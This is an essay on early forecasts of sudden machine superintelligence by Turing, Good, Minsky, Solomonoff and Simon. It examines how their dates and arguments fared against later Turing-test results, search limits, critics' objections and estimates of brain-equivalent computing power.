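# Early forecasts of sudden machine superintelligence and how their reasoning has fared

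## What the pioneers forecast and what a discontinuity is

Between 1950 and 1985, four researchers, Alan Turing, I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and Ray Solomonoff, argued that machines able to think or to improve themselves would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good gave the idea its best-known name, "intelligence explosion", by which he meant the runaway improvement he expected once machines start designing better machines. Most of the dates the four men gave have passed, but people who expect a sudden leap in artificial intelligence (AI) today still rely on versions of their reasoning about what would follow once such machines existed.

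### Four forecasters

Turing (1912–1954) was the British mathematician who in 1936 worked out on paper what a general-purpose computer could do. In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", he predicted that computers would have a fairly modest skill in about fifty years. A computer would imitate a person in typed conversation well enough that an average questioner would have at most a 70 per cent chance of telling the two apart after five minutes.

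A year later Turing made a much bigger claim and gave no date. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, he asked his listeners to assume for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible, and then looked at the consequences. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He supported this in one sentence, saying that the machines would not die and could converse with each other to sharpen their wits. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

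Good was a mathematician and cryptologist who had worked with Turing during the war. He changed his forecast dates repeatedly, and Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, quotes four of his forecasts. In 1959 Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a date between 1972 and 1989. This estimate assumed that it would happen within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. He expected that a machine good enough to design a better one would then set off an "explosion". In 1962 he named 1978, at a cost that works out at between $50 million and $5 billion. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and thought it more likely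 than not that one would be built before the end of the century. By 1970 his estimate was "c. 1994 ± 10".

Over eleven years, Good's central date moved from 1979 to 1994, so the predicted wait grew slightly longer. A useful artificial brain and an ultraintelligent machine are different targets, so the comparison is rough. He continued to expect an intelligence explosion as his date moved later.

Minsky (1927–2016) worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1957 and co-founded its AI laboratory in 1959, according to NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. He had earlier co-written the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the summer meeting that gave the field its name. The opening of the proposal, which Dr. Dobb's reprinted for the workshop's fiftieth anniversary, lists machines that "improve themselves" among its aims.

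His own forecasts were vague about timing. In 1961, aged 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". In September 1966 he wrote that programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement would start "a rapid evolutionary process", but the passage, quoted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, gives no date. In 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". A far more precise forecast appeared under his name in 1970, but he disowned it.

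Solomonoff (1926–2009) trained as a physicist and spent his career on machines that learn by induction, predicting what comes next from examples. He published his forecast in 1985, after the early period ended in 1980 and well after the years from 1956 to 1973, where Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype. He still belongs with the other three. His wife, Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, lists him among the main participants at Dartmouth and describes a lifelong friendship with Minsky that began in 1952. He also put the argument into equations, which the others had not done.

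In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) described a series of milestones. The first still to come was a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take from 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. A machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and one that could read almost any English text, might follow in as little as five or ten years. A machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in mathematics, science and industry would come a few years after that. He allowed about ten more years for machines to equal the whole computer science community, and about eleven more for them to exceed it many times over.

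He did not add these intervals up. If we use his likelier range for the theory and take "a few years" to mean three, human-level machines arrive between 1995 and 2023 and the far more capable ones between 2016 and 2044. His outer limit for the theory moves the last of those dates to about 2069. This forecast is much more cautious than Good's, and a large part of its range is still in the future.

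### Can one trust the Life quotation?

The most famous of these forecasts is also the least trustworthy. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Then it would begin to educate itself and reach genius level in a few months. A few months after that, its powers would be "incalculable".

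Minsky denied it, and Muehlhauser collected evidence of his denials. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal repudiating the quotations. Daniel Crevier, another historian, reports that Minsky vehemently denied this sentence when he saw it in print. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called it "made up".

Bert Raphael, one of the heads of the Shakey project, also complained. He told McCorduck that his group was switching computer systems during Darrach's visit and "never demonstrated anything for him". But Darrach opens with an eyewitness account of a demonstration in which the robot sets off down a corridor at about four miles an hour, inspects one room after another, and pushes a ramp into place to reach a block. According to Crevier, the real machine could barely manage straight corridors. Darrach also writes that Shakey could roam the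 moon for months without a signal from earth. He misspells the robot's name throughout and calls Alan Turing "Ronald Turing".

Some evidence suggests the quotation is genuine. Darrach wrote that he had checked the prophecy with other researchers, many of whom answered "give us 15 years". That would be an odd detail to add to an invented quotation, though an unreliable reporter could have invented both. The mechanism it describes is certainly Minsky's, since he had endorsed the idea of self-improving programs four years earlier. Nobody seems to have a copy of the rebuttal, and Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether one survived.

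Minsky's later account of his own views may not be reliable either. He remembered agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest endorsement of that line by Minsky that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1981. In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of filmed recollections, Minsky recalled predicting to Stanley Kubrick, the director of *2001*, that computers in that year would have very good voices but would probably not understand much of what they were saying. If he remembered correctly, the *Life* quotation seems even more out of character, but so does the sentence he signed in 1967, in which he predicted that the problem would be largely solved within a generation. People tend to recall their old forecasts as wiser than they were, and Minsky may have done the same.

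On balance, the denial is more credible than the quotation. Two historians date the denial close to the event, a second witness independently accuses the same reporter of fabrication, and readers can check some of the errors in the article itself. Minsky may have said something similar in conversation, but Darrach is the only source for the specific numbers, three to eight years and then a few months. Minsky's signed writing from 1966 and 1967 is a much safer basis for judging what he thought.

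The wording also changes as people repeat it. *Life* quoted Minsky as saying of computers in control that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". American Heritage (2001) turned this into a forecast with a deadline, "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets", and attached it to his 1967 statement. Muehlhauser's careful transcription of the three-to-eight-years passage is also a few words off, with the machine "able to" educate itself where *Life* printed "begin to".

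Relying on published forecasts also introduces a less obvious bias. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no view on how quickly human-level machines would come. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. The four men discussed here did publish their forecasts, so we can't assume they represent their field.

### Three claims that travel together

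The table sets the forecasts side by side. Good's entries and Minsky's for 1961 and 1967 follow the passages in Muehlhauser.

| Author | Year | Claimed date | Mechanism | Claimed speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | About 2000, for passing as human in a short conversation | Teaching a machine like a child | None |
| Turing | 1951 | None | Machines do not die and learn from each other | "Not long" |
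| Good | 1959 | 1972–1989 | Machines design better machines | "Explosion", no figure |
| Good | 1962 | 1978 | Same | Same |
| Good | 1965 | Before 2001, more likely than not | Same | Same |
| Good | 1970 | 1984–2004 | Same | Same |
| Minsky | 1961 | "Within our lifetime" | None | None |
| Minsky | 1966 | None | Programs improve themselves | "Rapid", no figure |
| Minsky | 1967 | "Within a generation" | None | None |
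| Minsky, according to Darrach (disowned) | 1970 | 1973–1978 | The machine educates itself | Average to genius in months |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | Human level about 1995–2023, far beyond it 2016–2044 | Machines join the research that makes computing cheaper | At least a hundredfold in about 11 years |

The last column contains less than these men's reputation would suggest. Only two entries give a figure for the speed. Solomonoff's is in years, and the other, a quotation that Minsky disowned, is in months. Anyone who cites the pioneers as predicting a rise from human level to far beyond it within months is relying on Darrach's report of what Minsky said.

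The date, the mechanism and the speed have separate columns because they are separate claims, though people often treat them as one. A date forecast is a claim about when machines will reach a given level of intelligence. A mechanism is a reason for progress to accelerate, such as machines taking over the work of designing machines. The speed is how fast ability climbs after machines reach the given level. The mechanism and speed together make a conditional forecast of what will follow if machines reach that level, whatever the year.

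Each of these can be right or wrong independently of the others. Good's date failed when 1978 passed without a machine able to design its successor. That didn't show whether such a machine would set off an explosion, because none had been built. If someone had built one on time, his date would have been right, but the explosion might still not have happened, for example because each improvement took more work to find than the one before. A mechanism can also be real but weak. If machines help to design machines, and the yearly rate of improvement rises from 20 to 25 per cent as a result, the loop exists but is too weak to count as an explosion.

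Good himself kept the two questions apart. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012; lukeprog is Muehlhauser's pseudonym) reproduces a 1970 passage in which Good argued that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon would justify discussing it, because the repercussions would be enormous. That argument doesn't depend on the 1994 date being right.

Separating the forecast of when machines will reach human level from the forecast of what happens next makes the second hard to fault, since it cannot fail until machines reach that level. The missed dates should still count against it, though how much depends on why the forecaster missed them. Someone who badly underestimated how hard it is to reach human level may have misunderstood the problem, and the same misunderstanding could underlie their view of what comes next.

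### Fast growth and discontinuity

"Explosion", "rapid" and "not long" could all describe either merely fast growth or a discontinuity, which is a jump in capability well above the earlier trend.

Suppose some measure of capability starts at 1 and doubles every year. After five years it stands at 32, and on trend it will reach 64 in the sixth. That growth is fast, but it isn't a discontinuity. Neither is reaching 32,768 in year fifteen, even though the world may look very different by then, because anyone could have forecast that figure by extending the trend from the first few years. It would be a discontinuity if the measure jumped from 32 to 65,536 in the sixth year, because that is ten years earlier than the trend would have reached that level.

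It is useful to measure a jump in years of progress at the old trend's rate, because the raw factor means very little by itself. A rise of about a thousandfold in one year would be extraordinary on the curve above, but it would be below the trend on a curve that had been doubling every month, which would normally rise 4,096-fold in a year.

An intelligence explosion in Good's sense need not contain any single jump. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before, no step looks dramatic next to its neighbour, but the times add up to only ten years, at which point the curve on paper reaches infinity. Someone who had projected steady yearly doubling would be increasingly and eventually enormously wrong, while someone who had spotted the shortening intervals early would not be surprised at all. A claim of discontinuity therefore has to specify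 the trend being broken, and the sensible choice is the one a careful observer would have drawn from the data before the speed-up.

One also has to say what the vertical axis measures. For AI, two common choices are computing power and benchmark scores. Computing power is the amount of calculation available, counted in arithmetic operations, either per second for a machine or in total for a job. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, used to compare different systems or the same system at different times.

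Many of the systems that researchers now compare in this way are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Adjustable numbers set how strongly each unit affects the others. Training automatically adjusts these numbers over a huge quantity of examples until the network's answers improve. Programmers do not write the resulting skills by hand, and usually find out what a network can do by testing it.

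However, steady progress can look like a sudden jump, depending on what a test measures. If a task has ten steps and one mistake spoils the whole, a system whose reliability on each step rises evenly from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent will complete the full task 0.1 per cent, then 3 per cent, then 35 per cent of the time.

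## How they arrived at their dates and why the dates failed

Turing was the only one of these forecasters before Solomonoff to give calculations alongside his date, but the date doesn't follow from them. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing 1950) describes an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing thought a computer would need a store of about a billion binary digits (125 megabytes) to play it well. He based this on estimates of the brain's storage and on his belief that thinking uses very little of it. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that about sixty people working at that pace for fifty years might be able to fill the store with instructions.

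Turing's arithmetic is correct, since 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is just under 1.1 billion. This assumes that everyone works every day and, as Turing added, that nothing goes into the wastepaper basket. But Turing also assumed the fifty years, so the calculation shows only that the typing was manageable. The job amounts to a million days' work, which would take sixty people about 46 years and six hundred people less than five.

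Turing proposed instead to write a simple program that could learn, as a child's mind does, and then educate it. He didn't estimate how long finding such a program would take, and warned only that the first attempt was unlikely to be a good one. His date therefore depended on the speed of future research, which he could only guess. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views.

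Two years later Turing sounded much more cautious. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot describes a BBC radio discussion from January 1952 between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman and two others. Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance in the game with, in Newman's words, "no questions barred". Proudfoot concludes that Turing never predicted a pass around the year 2000, and the 1950 wording supports her. It forecast only that the average interrogator would be wrong at least three times in ten after five minutes, which Turing didn't call a pass. He therefore made two forecasts, a modest one for about 2000 and a more demanding one for 2052 at the earliest.

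### How Turing's two forecasts turned out

No program had convincingly succeeded by 2000. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had persuaded ten of 30 judges (33 per cent) that it was human. One of the judges, writing in Communications of the ACM, described five-minute sessions with a person on one side of the screen and a chatbot on the other, much as Turing had specified. Read literally, Turing's modest forecast had come true, fourteen years late. But the evidence is thin, because with only 30 judges, chance means that the program's true success rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 53 per cent. Goostman also posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges a reason to excuse its odd English.

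Better evidence arrived with large language models, which are neural networks that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it. In the public online game behind *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), players took OpenAI's model GPT-4 for a human about half the time when it was given the most successful set of instructions. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a follow-up controlled experiment with 500 people. Each interrogator had five minutes with a single partner, either a person or one of three programs. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54 per cent of games and real people in 67 per cent. They judged ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to be human in 22 per cent. The experimenters had included it to check that interrogators could recognise a weak program.

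A test with a single partner is easier for the machine than Turing intended, because the interrogator has no real person to compare it with. Jones and Bergen returned to his format in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026; earlier version released in 2025). Their 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers played 1,023 games, each with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who used slang, and 36 per cent of the time when it was told little more than to seem human. Even the lower rate is above Turing's level.

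Turing's fifty-year prediction therefore took about 73 years to come true if one accepts a test with a single conversation partner, and about 75 if one requires his own format. A delay of about half the original period is quite good for an early AI forecast. His storage estimate was further off. Llama 3.1, one of the winning models, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At the usual 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6,500 times the billion binary digits he predicted.

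The 30 per cent line is also rather low. In the three-party test, the online workers chose ELIZA over a real person in 27 per cent of games. Some of them explained that an AI wouldn't be so rude. Interrogators in 2000 had no polite chatbots to compare it with, so ELIZA might not have done as well then, but the figure suggests that Turing's line is close to what a very simple program can manage.

Longer conversations are a better test of his demanding forecast. Temtsin (2025, *A Rigorous Turing Test*) ran the three-party game with GPT-4 and no time limit, and only one participant mistook the model for the human. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, and Temtsin suspects that short time limits explain the earlier successes. Results from newer models have since weakened that explanation. When Jones and Bergen extended the game to 15 minutes, interrogators chose GPT-5 over the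 real person 59 per cent of the time, while ELIZA's share fell to 17 per cent.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) removed the time limit and let judges ask whatever they liked, in Finnish. They expected the judges to win, because models are trained on far less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish. In 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges identified ChatGPT 5.2 correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were too unsure to count. Judges who relied on language did worst, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author.

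Thirty-six games are too few to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine, and Jones and Bergen leave testing experts in AI or psychology as judges to future work. Still, a machine clearly stands some chance with no questions barred, 74 years after Turing said it would take at least a hundred. Language models reached the easy version later than he predicted and the hard one sooner, with about three years between them instead of the more than fifty he expected.

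### Good, Minsky and Simon

Good gave even less support for his dates than Turing did. His 1962 forecast, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, describes a series of steps. Researchers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably build one with that of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, "the baby Newton". They would then educate the machine and ask it to design a better one. Good then guessed 1978, "for what it is worth", without estimating how long any step would take.

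He doesn't seem to have based his successive guesses on measured progress. The expected wait went from 20 years in 1959 to 16 in 1962 and 24 in 1970, when only nine should have remained by his 1959 guess. The 1965 forecast is harder to fault, because he called it only more likely than not, and events with those odds often don't happen. His 1959 error bars were far too narrow. He had allowed for a factor of one and a half, but if we count the language models of 2023 as the first "really useful artificial brain", the wait was 64 years, more than three times his central guess.

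The generation Minsky allowed in his 1967 forecast, "within a generation," ended sometime in the 1990s. He had already given a similar date to a journalist at Fortune. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports his prediction that in thirty years computers would in many ways be smarter than people. Minsky also thought that a machine capable of a reasonable conversation might exist "in ten years." He said it might take five if researchers worked hard and might never happen if they loafed. He evidently expected conversation to be one of the earlier milestones, but it took closer to sixty years than ten and came long after machines had beaten the world chess champion.

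The most specific forecasts of the period came from Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. In a 1957 talk, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, discover an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics would value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. Three years before the deadline, Burck found that Simon still stood by all four predictions. No chess program could then play much better than an advanced novice, and Burck remarked that repeated hearings of the Illiac Suite, the best-known computer composition, tended to exasperate people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

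In another forecast, which is quoted even more often, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks this sounds more extreme out of context, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as those that require handling rough and irregular surroundings.

The context excuses Simon's forecast less than Muehlhauser suggests. Comparative advantage concerns which tasks are worth handing over, and it can leave people employed even if machines are better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary should still operate and hire a typist. Simon's economics softened his forecast about jobs, but his explicit claim about what machines would be technically able to do by 1980 was still wrong.

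### Why success on small problems did not spread

Simon and Minsky had some evidence for their forecasts. By 1956 Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had a program that proved theorems from Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, in at least one case more elegantly than Russell and Whitehead had. Arthur Samuel of IBM had a draughts program that consistently beat him. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck later recalled that the young researchers believed a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that anyone who isolated these principles in chess could apply them anywhere.

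Good's lizard rests on much the same inference, since he assumed that more money would turn a small working version into a large one. Turing relied on this inference least, because he had almost no working programs to extrapolate from. By 1982 critics were calling it the "first-step fallacy".

The predicted dates failed partly because search time grows exponentially with the number of steps needed to solve a problem. Many early programs solved problems by trying possible sequences of steps until one reached the goal. If there are ten options at every step and a computer can check a thousand sequences a second, checking every three-step sequence takes one second, and each additional step multiplies that time by ten.

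| Steps to the solution | Sequences to check | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 second |
| 6 | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 9 | 1 billion | 12 days |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 32 years |
| 15 | 1,000 trillion | 32,000 years |

A three-step demonstration looks impressive but gives the audience no sign that a problem five times as long is hopeless. Faster hardware hardly helps, because a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only three more steps. Burck puts the number of possible choices in a game of draughts at 10⁴⁰. A machine that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10²³ years, some twenty trillion times the age of the universe.

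Researchers knew this. In the 1952 broadcast, Newman pointed out that one could write a program in an hour or two to analyse every possible game of chess, but it would take "thousands of millions of years" to finish. Turing agreed that the time factor would involve "all the real technical difficulty".

Their answer was the heuristic, a rule of thumb for choosing which options the program should examine. In the example above, a heuristic that cuts ten options to three at each step reduces the twelve-step problem from a trillion sequences to about 531,000, and the time from 32 years to nine minutes. This helps far more than faster hardware. Samuel's program used heuristics and also learned from past positions which ones tended to turn out well.

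A good heuristic contains knowledge about the problem. A programmer can supply that knowledge for draughts in terms of pieces and positions on a small board, but nobody knew how to write it down for ordinary life. For example, to translate "She took the tart out of the oven because it was burning" into French, a translator has to decide whether "it" means the tart, which is feminine, or the oven, which is masculine. If the sentence ends with "because it was needed for the bread", "it" means the oven instead. Grammar doesn't settle either case, so the translator has to know that tarts burn and that bakers put bread in ovens, along with an enormous number of similar facts that people never think to mention.

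In 1963, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that first-rate machine translation would need some primitive notion of meaning, and that the next step was "a rather formidable one". Three years later, an American advisory committee reported that there was no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any. The US government then cancelled its funding for the work.

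The computer scientist Danny Hillis saw the mood change at MIT's AI laboratory. He remembered it growing explosively when he arrived in 1974, but when he joined as a graduate student a few years later, "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that".

### The critics, and where they went wrong

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had identified much of the trouble by 1965. In "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a report for the RAND Corporation, he argued that the field repeatedly made quick progress on simple problems and then stalled. He thought that people, instead of working through a list of alternatives, notice what matters in a situation, tolerate ambiguity and stay vaguely aware of everything else. He saw no way to turn these abilities into explicit rules. On this view, a few early successes were no evidence that the field could go the rest of the way, just as climbing a tree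 is no progress towards the moon.

Historians of the field disagree about how good this critique was. Muehlhauser expected to side with those who dismiss it, then read the report and found it largely correct and "quite impressive in hindsight". He also found that AI researchers hardly answered it at the time and often misrepresented it when they did. The obvious reply was that the failure of current programs doesn't show that later ones will fail, and Dreyfus's opponents made this point with chess. Dreyfus had scorned the quality of computer chess, and in 1967 a program that Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT beat him in a game.

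The second famous attack, a 1973 report by the British applied mathematician James Lighthill, did more damage. Lighthill had reviewed the field for the government body that funded it. He argued that programs that worked on toy problems failed on larger ones because of the "combinatorial explosion", the growth of search described above. He saw value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but very little in the work on general-purpose intelligent machines that was supposed to link them. In response to the report, the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

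John McCarthy, who had co-organised the Dartmouth workshop and now ran AI research at Stanford, replied that Lighthill had left out the field's actual subject, problem solving. McCarthy thought it was worth studying in its own right, whether or not the results helped factories or explained brains. His reply defended the research but not the predicted dates, and Lighthill was right about those. Researchers already knew Lighthill's main technical point, though, and had been writing heuristics for over fifteen years because of it.

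The critics' claims held up less well later. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", although other passages show that he meant a computer running the hand-written rules of his time. That narrower claim still looks right, because language models don't work from hand-written rules, but they do run on digital computers, so the broader claim was wrong. Lighthill expected the middle ground between automation and brain science to come to nothing, but general-purpose systems now occupy it.

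Ulric Neisser, a psychologist whom Burck interviewed, doubted that anybody would soon program a machine with the emotions and mixed motives that shape human thought. Language models easily imitate these, whether or not they have anything like them. In Jones and Bergen's three-party test, asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify the models.

The critics' biggest mistake, which many optimists shared, was to assume that someone must understand a skill before a machine could have it. Samuel, a moderate, told Burck that instructing a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of understanding than the intelligence the machine will simulate. Burck applied this to Shakespeare, arguing that the programmer would first have to decide exactly what makes Shakespeare so good and then write it out as rules, possibly at several times the length of the plays. If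 that were true, progress would indeed have been hopelessly slow. But people can train a neural network to perform a skill without having to understand it themselves.

Turing had seen this possibility in 1950, when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it. Shannon came close in 1961. He suspected that pattern recognition and translation would need machines whose individual components had no easily described function, and that such machines might be very hard to invent. He also judged the timing well. In 1963 he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve networks for a decade or two, and thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future".

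### Who gave a date and who did not

Shannon rarely appears in lists of early AI forecasts because he didn't name a year. Most of his colleagues didn't either, and this distorts the record. Suppose that in a field of 100 researchers, 20 expect human-level machines within twenty years and 80 expect a much longer wait. If half of the optimists publish a date and only one in twenty of the others do, the literature will contain ten optimistic forecasts and four cautious ones. A historian who reads all fourteen will conclude that about seven in ten researchers expected success within twenty years, when only two in ten did.

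The record is even smaller than this. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 forecasts of human-level AI, and only five were made by the earliest AI scientists before 1971. Its compilers found just three more from the next two decades. Later writers narrow the selection further because they prefer to quote the boldest lines.

A survey avoids the problem by asking everyone. The earliest that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1972 and covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, published it in 1973. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27 per cent of respondents said within 20 years, 32 per cent said in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent said in more than 50. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

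Nearly three-quarters of these specialists didn't expect human-level machines before 1992. Good's 1970 estimate, with its central date of 1994, would have put him just outside the most optimistic quarter, and he was forecasting something far beyond human level. The survey came too late to show whether some respondents had been much more hopeful in 1965, and it didn't record how confident they were.

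Other evidence suggests that caution was common earlier. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group that expected machines alone to do little thinking of military significance before 1980. That left perhaps fifteen years in which people and computers would think best in partnership, though Licklider allowed that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". At a panel in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that an existing computer, the IBM 704, could read printed letters faster than a person if properly programmed. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied that these were nice bets, "but how long do we have to wait?"

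In 1977 McCarthy gave the widest range of all, telling a reporter that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". He said the work would require nearly two Einsteins and about a third of a Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins coming first. He may have come to this view only through disappointment, since according to the roboticist Hans Moravec, he founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

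McCarthy's range of 1982 to 2477 is no use for planning, and almost nothing could prove it wrong. But he identified what Turing's sixty programmers and Good's cost estimates had left out, which was the need for ideas that nobody had had yet. A forecaster can schedule typing and budget for hardware, but has no rate of work from which to calculate when someone will have a new idea.

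## How much computing power and what kind of machine they expected

Turing didn't expect hardware to be the obstacle, and wrote in 1950 that the problem was "mainly one of programming". He thought computers probably didn't need to get any faster, because their counterparts to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and he favoured the lower ones.

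His speed comparison leaves out how many nerve cells work at the same time. A machine that does one operation at a time, a thousand times faster than a nerve cell, does only as much work as a thousand nerve cells, and a brain has billions.

### Good's hundred billion dollars

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good estimated that the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections. He expected electronic parts to switch perhaps a million times faster than neurons. On those figures, a machine that dealt with one neuron at a time would be 5,000 times too slow, even before it handled any of the connections. Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working at once. He wasn't certain, because neurons are unreliable and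 a machine made of reliable parts might need far fewer operations than a brain.

Good guessed, without explaining why, that an artificial neuron would cost ten dollars, so that a hundred billion dollars might pay for all the neurons "of a whole man". That sum would buy ten billion neurons, twice his figure for the cortex. Neuroscientists now estimate that the whole brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cortex, so at Good's price a whole brain's worth would cost about $860 billion.

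Good also doubted that anyone would pay for the machine. Another writer had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth £100 billion to the world, and Good used Keynes as a unit for measuring the machine's value. He thought it unlikely that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a Keynes, which was about $280 million, or roughly $3 billion in today's money. He added that even this might be hard to get "without first building the machine".

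The AI company Anthropic now spends that much in about a month. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, it spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Good badly underestimated how much would eventually be spent, but he was more or less right about the order of events, since most of the money came after language models had started to work.

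### Moravec's missing factor of a million

Hans Moravec, then working on robot vision at Stanford, made the opposite case to Turing's in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He argued that AI researchers' computers were about a million times too weak, and that this was a major reason for the field's disappointing results.

He began with vision, estimating that a person's visual system performs 10,000 simple operations a second, such as picking out edges, on images of a million points each. His laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He then checked this against the whole nervous system. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second, which comes to 4 × 10¹³ bits a second. The PDP-10 managed at most about 10⁷, so the gap was again in the millions.

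Moravec thought industry could close this gap in ten years. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years, and he expected cheap microprocessors to make it fall a hundredfold in the next five years, then tenfold in the five after that. A small computer not much weaker than the PDP-10 cost about $1,000 in 1976, so a million of them would cost a billion dollars. After a thousandfold fall in price, the same computing power would cost a million dollars in 1986.

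Moravec compared AI to early aviation. Without a strong enough engine, flight is very hard, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly, and the designer can refine the wings later. He claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, and that weak computers were forcing researchers to look for cleverer solutions that might not exist. He accused influential colleagues of snobbery for wanting AI to resemble theoretical physics, with laws of intelligence that someone had to discover first.

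John McCarthy, Moravec's supervisor, replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He agreed that the shortest path to AI might include a million times more computing power. But he saw no guarantee that current ideas would be enough even with a billion times more, and he thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. He called Moravec's claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false".

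McCarthy also proposed a good test, based on the fact that a slow computer can do anything a fast one can if it has enough memory and the user is willing to wait. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 should need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to process one picture as fully as a person does. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he knew how to solve vision by brute force, he could have shown it working slowly.

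This is a strong objection to the claim that the methods were known, but it covers only the time needed to run a finished program, and a neural network must first be trained. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. A computer that did a million operations a second, roughly the PDP-10's speed, could classify one picture in under three hours, but would take about 300,000 years to train the network. McCarthy was right that people could make up for slow hardware by waiting longer for a program to run, but the wait to train such a network would have been far too long.

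### What a brain's worth of hardware costs now

Brain-equivalent hardware is hardware that matches the estimated processing capacity of one human brain. Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for his Open Philanthropy report, considered several ways of estimating this capacity. The one he trusted most estimates the arithmetic needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do what the brain does. For example, if a hundred trillion connections each carry about one signal a second, and each signal takes ten operations to process, the total is 10¹⁵ operations a second.

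Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on this. The estimate assumes the right software, plus enough memory and fast enough links to keep the processors busy.

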